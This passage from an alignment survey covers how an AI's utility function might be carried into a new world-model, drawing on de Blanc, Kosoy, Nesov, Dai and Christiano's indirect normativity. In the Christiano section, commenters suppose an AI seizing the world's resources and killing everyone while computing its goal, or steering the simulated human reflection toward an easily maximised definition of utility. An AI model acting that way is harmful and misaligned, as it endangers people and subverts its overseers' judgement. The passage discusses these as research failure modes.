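where both sums are over all actions x. D is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero if they are equal. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in each of the last two terms, which makes the sizes of the tables incompatible. His description in words gives the version here.)

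In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A computer search for φ gave the correspondence below. The last column shows what would happen to a goal different from the one in his example.

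| Square in the new corridor | Square in the old corridor | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second square from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. But if it had wanted to stand on the second square, it would now value the middle square about half as much. That trade-off comes only from how the two corridors fit together, not from any choice by the designer.

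De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends, but his figures show that the middle square of the new corridor returns to itself only about 28% of the time. His search also found several different solutions, and he reported the best from ten runs.

He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also doesn't cover continuous models, or agents whose sensors change. A more basic limit is that φ depends only on the structure of the two models. Suppose a stranger in a sealed room is equally likely to be happy or miserable, and nothing the agent ever sees depends on which. Each model has one state for each case, but swapping the two states in one model doesn't change any prediction. The method therefore can't determine in which new state the stranger is happy, although the agent may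 care a great deal about the stranger's happiness.

De Blanc suggests that a programmer write the utility function for one model that people understand, and have it translated to every other model before anyone switches the agent on. This part of his plan suits UDT well because the agent would start with preferences about all the worlds it considers possible.

### Searching reality for a human model

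Kosoy also starts from a model that people understand, but she wants the agent to search for it in reality. In *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, she suggests that human preferences refer to an "innate" model, which we inherit or acquire in early childhood. It describes the world mostly in terms of humans, their emotions and their interactions. A utility function for human values would resemble her function for gliders, with this model in place of the Game of Life. The agent would care about anything that a short program can decode into the model's concepts, including biological humans and computer emulations of their brains.

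A commenter agreed that one should find the human "native domain" and map it to reality, but doubted that her formula does this. The Game of Life might be running as software on a computer in a world of quantum fields. If the encoding f must locate the gliders there, defining f is most of the work. If the universal prior must do this, its shortest programs will probably describe only physics, without the higher levels that people use. Requiring an exact Game of Life would also exclude a computer in which a cosmic ray occasionally changes a cell.

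Kosoy replied that the commenter seemed to treat the binary sequence as a stream of observations that the prior has to explain. In her proposal, f only sets a format, and the prior already includes programs that extract the cells from our physics. Those programs make the agent care about the game, even if none of them is the best explanation of anything.

This answers the objection for gliders, because the Game of Life has short, exact rules. The innate model is harder to use this way. Somebody has to write it down, and it presumably consists of rules of thumb about people, which real people often break. If the utility function penalises broken rules, as the glider function does, the agent might prefer simple simulated figures that follow the rules perfectly. If the function tolerates exceptions, someone has to decide which ones, and a wider range of things will count as people.

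The commenter instead proposed giving the programs that predict the world access to a simulator of the domain we care about, and examining how the best predictor uses it. To make predictors more likely to use the simulator, one could make it require less computation than a copy they build themselves, or let it supply information that is unavailable elsewhere. The commenter admitted that both tricks have serious flaws. A predictor may do better with its own slightly different simulator, such as one that accounts for cosmic rays.

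Kosoy's later physicalism gives values a more stable domain, but the designer still has to translate human values into it. Even in Ogren's 2025 version, the designer has to specify which programs simulate a miserable life.

### A ranking of strategies

In 2010, Nesov and Dai discussed whether one could state preferences without mentioning the world. Nesov treated the agent as software on an ordinary computer and defined its "syntactic preference" as an ordering of its strategies, meaning the outward behaviours it could adopt. Discoveries in physics can't make this ordering undefined. To interpret it, one places the agent's program in all possible world programs and restates the ordering of strategies as an ordering of the outcomes they produce.

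For example, suppose a program that controls a heater receives "cold" or "warm" and returns "on" or "off". It has four possible strategies, and the highest in its ordering returns "on" for "cold" and "off" for "warm". This ordering looks like a preference for a steady temperature in a world program where "on" heats the room, but like a preference for extremes in one where somebody has crossed the wires and "on" cools it.

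Dai objected that his preferences seem to depend logically on the ultimate nature of reality. He thought reality was all possible mathematical structures, but said he wouldn't know what he preferred until he worked out exactly what that meant. The heater's owner has a simpler version of this problem. She wants a steady temperature but can't rank the four strategies without an opinion about the wiring.

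One could give the program more inputs so that it can test the wires, and give a high rank to strategies that test them. But testing uses resources, and how much is worthwhile depends on how much weight the possibility of crossed wires should get. An updateless agent therefore arrives at a ranking of strategies after combining its values with its weights on worlds. Such a ranking is a clear way to write down the answer, and someone who already had it would never face an ontological crisis. But a person who doesn't know what reality is like can't produce it by introspection.

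Dai saw at least two alternatives. We could study how people carry their preferences over from one view of the world to another, and program an AI to do the same. Or we could find the correct account of reality and translate our preferences into it once. He thought "all mathematical structures" was a good candidate for that account, and that formalising it seemed very hard but not impossible. Nesov replied that with programs and strategies we at least know what we are working with, whereas nobody yet knows what "all mathematical structures" refers to. He admitted it was unclear what to do next.

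Nesov also thought people couldn't write out their preferences by hand, because human values contain too much detail, so an algorithm would have to extract them. Dai questioned this inference by imagining someone with the full range of human values who would nevertheless trade everything else for a universe filled with bliss. A designer could satisfy that person with a single, simple goal, and Dai asked how we know our own values aren't like that. Nesov answered that we couldn't tell whether a simplified goal was acceptable without first building something that judges moral questions more precisely than we do. This is a good reason not to risk using a simple goal, but it doesn't show how to extract a complicated one, and Nesov said his ideas about that were too vague to share.

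Kosoy later suggested extracting a human's utility function by defining a measure of how intelligently an agent pursues a given utility function, then finding the function that the human pursues most intelligently. Any behaviour scores perfectly on a function that rewards exactly that behaviour, so the search must also favour some functions over others, and she did not specify how. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that a rational agent would eventually come to act on some utility function, but objected that the method assumes people already do.

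### Leaving the answer to reflection

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (April 2012), Christiano proposed defining utility by what a person would conclude after thinking for as long as necessary. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying how to work out what is valuable, instead of specifying the values themselves.

The definition has two parts, H and T. H is the mathematical model of one person's brain that an exhaustive search would find to explain a set of brain scans. T is an imaginary computer with no limits on time or memory. H uses T to think about what should happen, and the process then outputs a number, which the AI tries to maximize. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, the LessWrong discussion of the proposal, Christiano expected the person to start by creating pleasant surroundings and a community of colleagues.

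In Nesov's terms, the axiom for U is that U equals the output of this process. The designer doesn't have to describe pain or happiness in terms of particles, or choose a set of possible worlds. One commenter called this "a nice answer" to the question of what the utility function's domain is.

The AI can affect the number because the people in the imaginary computer can simulate universes like ours, find the AI there, and base the number on what it does. They might, for example, give a high number if it replaces itself with a better-designed successor. The AI only has to reason about the likely result of this enormous computation, without running it, as an agent in Newcomb's problem reasons about a predictor. Christiano argued that an AI that reasons as well as we do would realise that the process would penalise torture, because we can realise this ourselves. If the AI can't reason this well,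 he thought, it could still borrow the models that humans have of each other, or ask them.

A commenter constructed a counterexample in which the designer replaces the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to calculate from the scans but practically impossible to reverse, and H begins by recovering the scans through exhaustive search. The definition still picks out the same number, and we can still guess that torture is bad according to it, but the AI can't work this out from the definition. The commenter also doubted that borrowing our models would help, because an AI with limited computing power might not be able to form a usable model of a human even from the original scans. If the AI asked us instead, the commenter wondered how we would answer when we can't define "torture" formally. Until the AI understands its goal, it might also take over the world's resources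 to calculate the number, and kill everyone in the process.

The AI might also influence the reflection itself. If the people in the computer study the AI to judge it, the AI can choose its behaviour to influence their deliberations, perhaps leading them to adopt a definition of utility that is easy to maximise. Another commenter recommended that the process take no input and not run the AI internally, at least until the people inside know how to do so safely. But they can't ignore the AI forever, because it has no reason to do anything if the number doesn't depend on its behaviour.

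The reflection could go wrong without any interference. One reader imagined being locked in a box for life to answer an obvious moral question, and giving the wrong answer out of spite. Another thought that organising a community of emulated people while preventing everyone's values from drifting was far too hard for a single person. The people inside would also realise that they were hypothetical, and Christiano admitted that learning this would change his views on how much hypothetical people matter. If human values are partly selfish, the people inside might direct the AI to benefit them instead of us. Christiano claims only that the proposal was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, and he doesn't consider it an adequate solution.

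In *Indirect Decision Theory*, Christiano applies the same idea to actions. He suggests defining U′(a) as how good he would judge the action a to be after an idealised process of reflection, and having the AI choose the action with the highest expected U′. If utility were defined on worlds in this way instead, the AI would still need a set of possible worlds, probabilities for them, and an account of what each action leads to. Actions are also easier to judge than entire worlds, and he can leave the choice of a decision theory to the reflection too. The reflection would have to make him wise enough to understand the consequences of each action, but he thinks he would only need to be as wise as the AI.

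An agent that maximises U′ is updateless only if the person would favour being updateless on reflection. When Omega asks for $100 after the coin has landed tails, the agent pays if it expects the idealised Christiano to approve of paying. Christiano is less sure that a successful AI can be built around U′. Maximising the expected utility of worlds might be a useful way to organise the parts of a powerful system, and U′ might not work as well for this.

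### Whether there is a correct translation

Christiano's 2012 proposal relies on the reflection reaching an answer we would accept. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a LessWrong post about another design, liked Christiano's proposal because it assumes less about the nature of morality. But the commenter also observed that people's moral views seem to depend heavily on their surroundings and the status games they play. If so, two equally sensible ways of setting up the reflection could give different results.

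Dai raised a more radical doubt in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), where he imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's model of the world consists of everyday objects, and its utility function takes a list of them as input. A prankster upgrades the model to modern particle physics. The model no longer supplies a list of everyday objects to the utility function, and the robot crashes.

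Dai thinks people are in a similar position. Our everyday models treat ourselves, other people and "dumb matter" as basic kinds of thing. We treat the amount of pain someone feels as a label attached to that person, although physics has no such labels. We avoid crashing because we never really upgrade. We keep the old model and the old values, and consult physics when it helps with a particular prediction, so nobody has to decide which movements of particles are pain. Dai calls this clever, but doubts it will work in a future where people have huge numbers of copies of themselves or merge into group minds with no clear boundaries.

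He then asks what is wrong with saying that "the solution set may just be null". Many people object to arbitrary moral rules, so they would want a translation based on some principle. But evolution put our models together haphazardly, and there may be no sufficiently principled way to translate them. He thinks feelings of nihilism would be legitimate if other approaches to moral philosophy also failed.

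Dai doesn't think losing faith in God is an example of people getting through an ontological crisis, or at least not a severe one, because a world of people and matter is just the old world with the number of gods reduced to zero. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a post on the blog *Bayesian Investor*, makes the related criticism that the standard examples tend to be cases where it is fairly obvious what humans would want. De Blanc's corridor is one of these.

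One commenter replied to Dai that the problem has too many solutions. Under many translations, the robot would still collect change in familiar surroundings, and further requirements would rule out some of these translations, but not necessarily all. This is plausible, but Dai's worry remains. If several translations meet every requirement people can agree on, choosing one of them is arbitrary, which is what those people wanted to avoid.

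Another commenter argued that our preferences already concern the real world, because the world determines what is in our models. Combining the process that turns the world into a model with the process that judges the model gives a process that judges the world. For the robot, this means running its old recognition software on whatever arrangement of particles is in front of it and counting the coins the software reports. The robot would work again, but a photograph that fooled the software would count as money. The method also can't supply judgements that the old process never made, such as how to count the people in a merged mind, if human brains have no settled way of doing so.

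The things we value may turn out not to be basic, or not to exist at all, and one reader thought the second case was far harder. If pain is a pattern of particles, "prevent pain" still refers to something, even if we can't yet say what. But if someone's idea of fairness depends on a free will outside the laws of physics, and no such free will exists, better physics won't reveal what that person's values were about.

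Dai hoped that some general algorithm might let an agent move from any ontology to any other, which could settle many ethical questions at once. He offered this as one possible way to understand one's real preferences and didn't claim it was the right one. By 2023 he had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and how people solve them.
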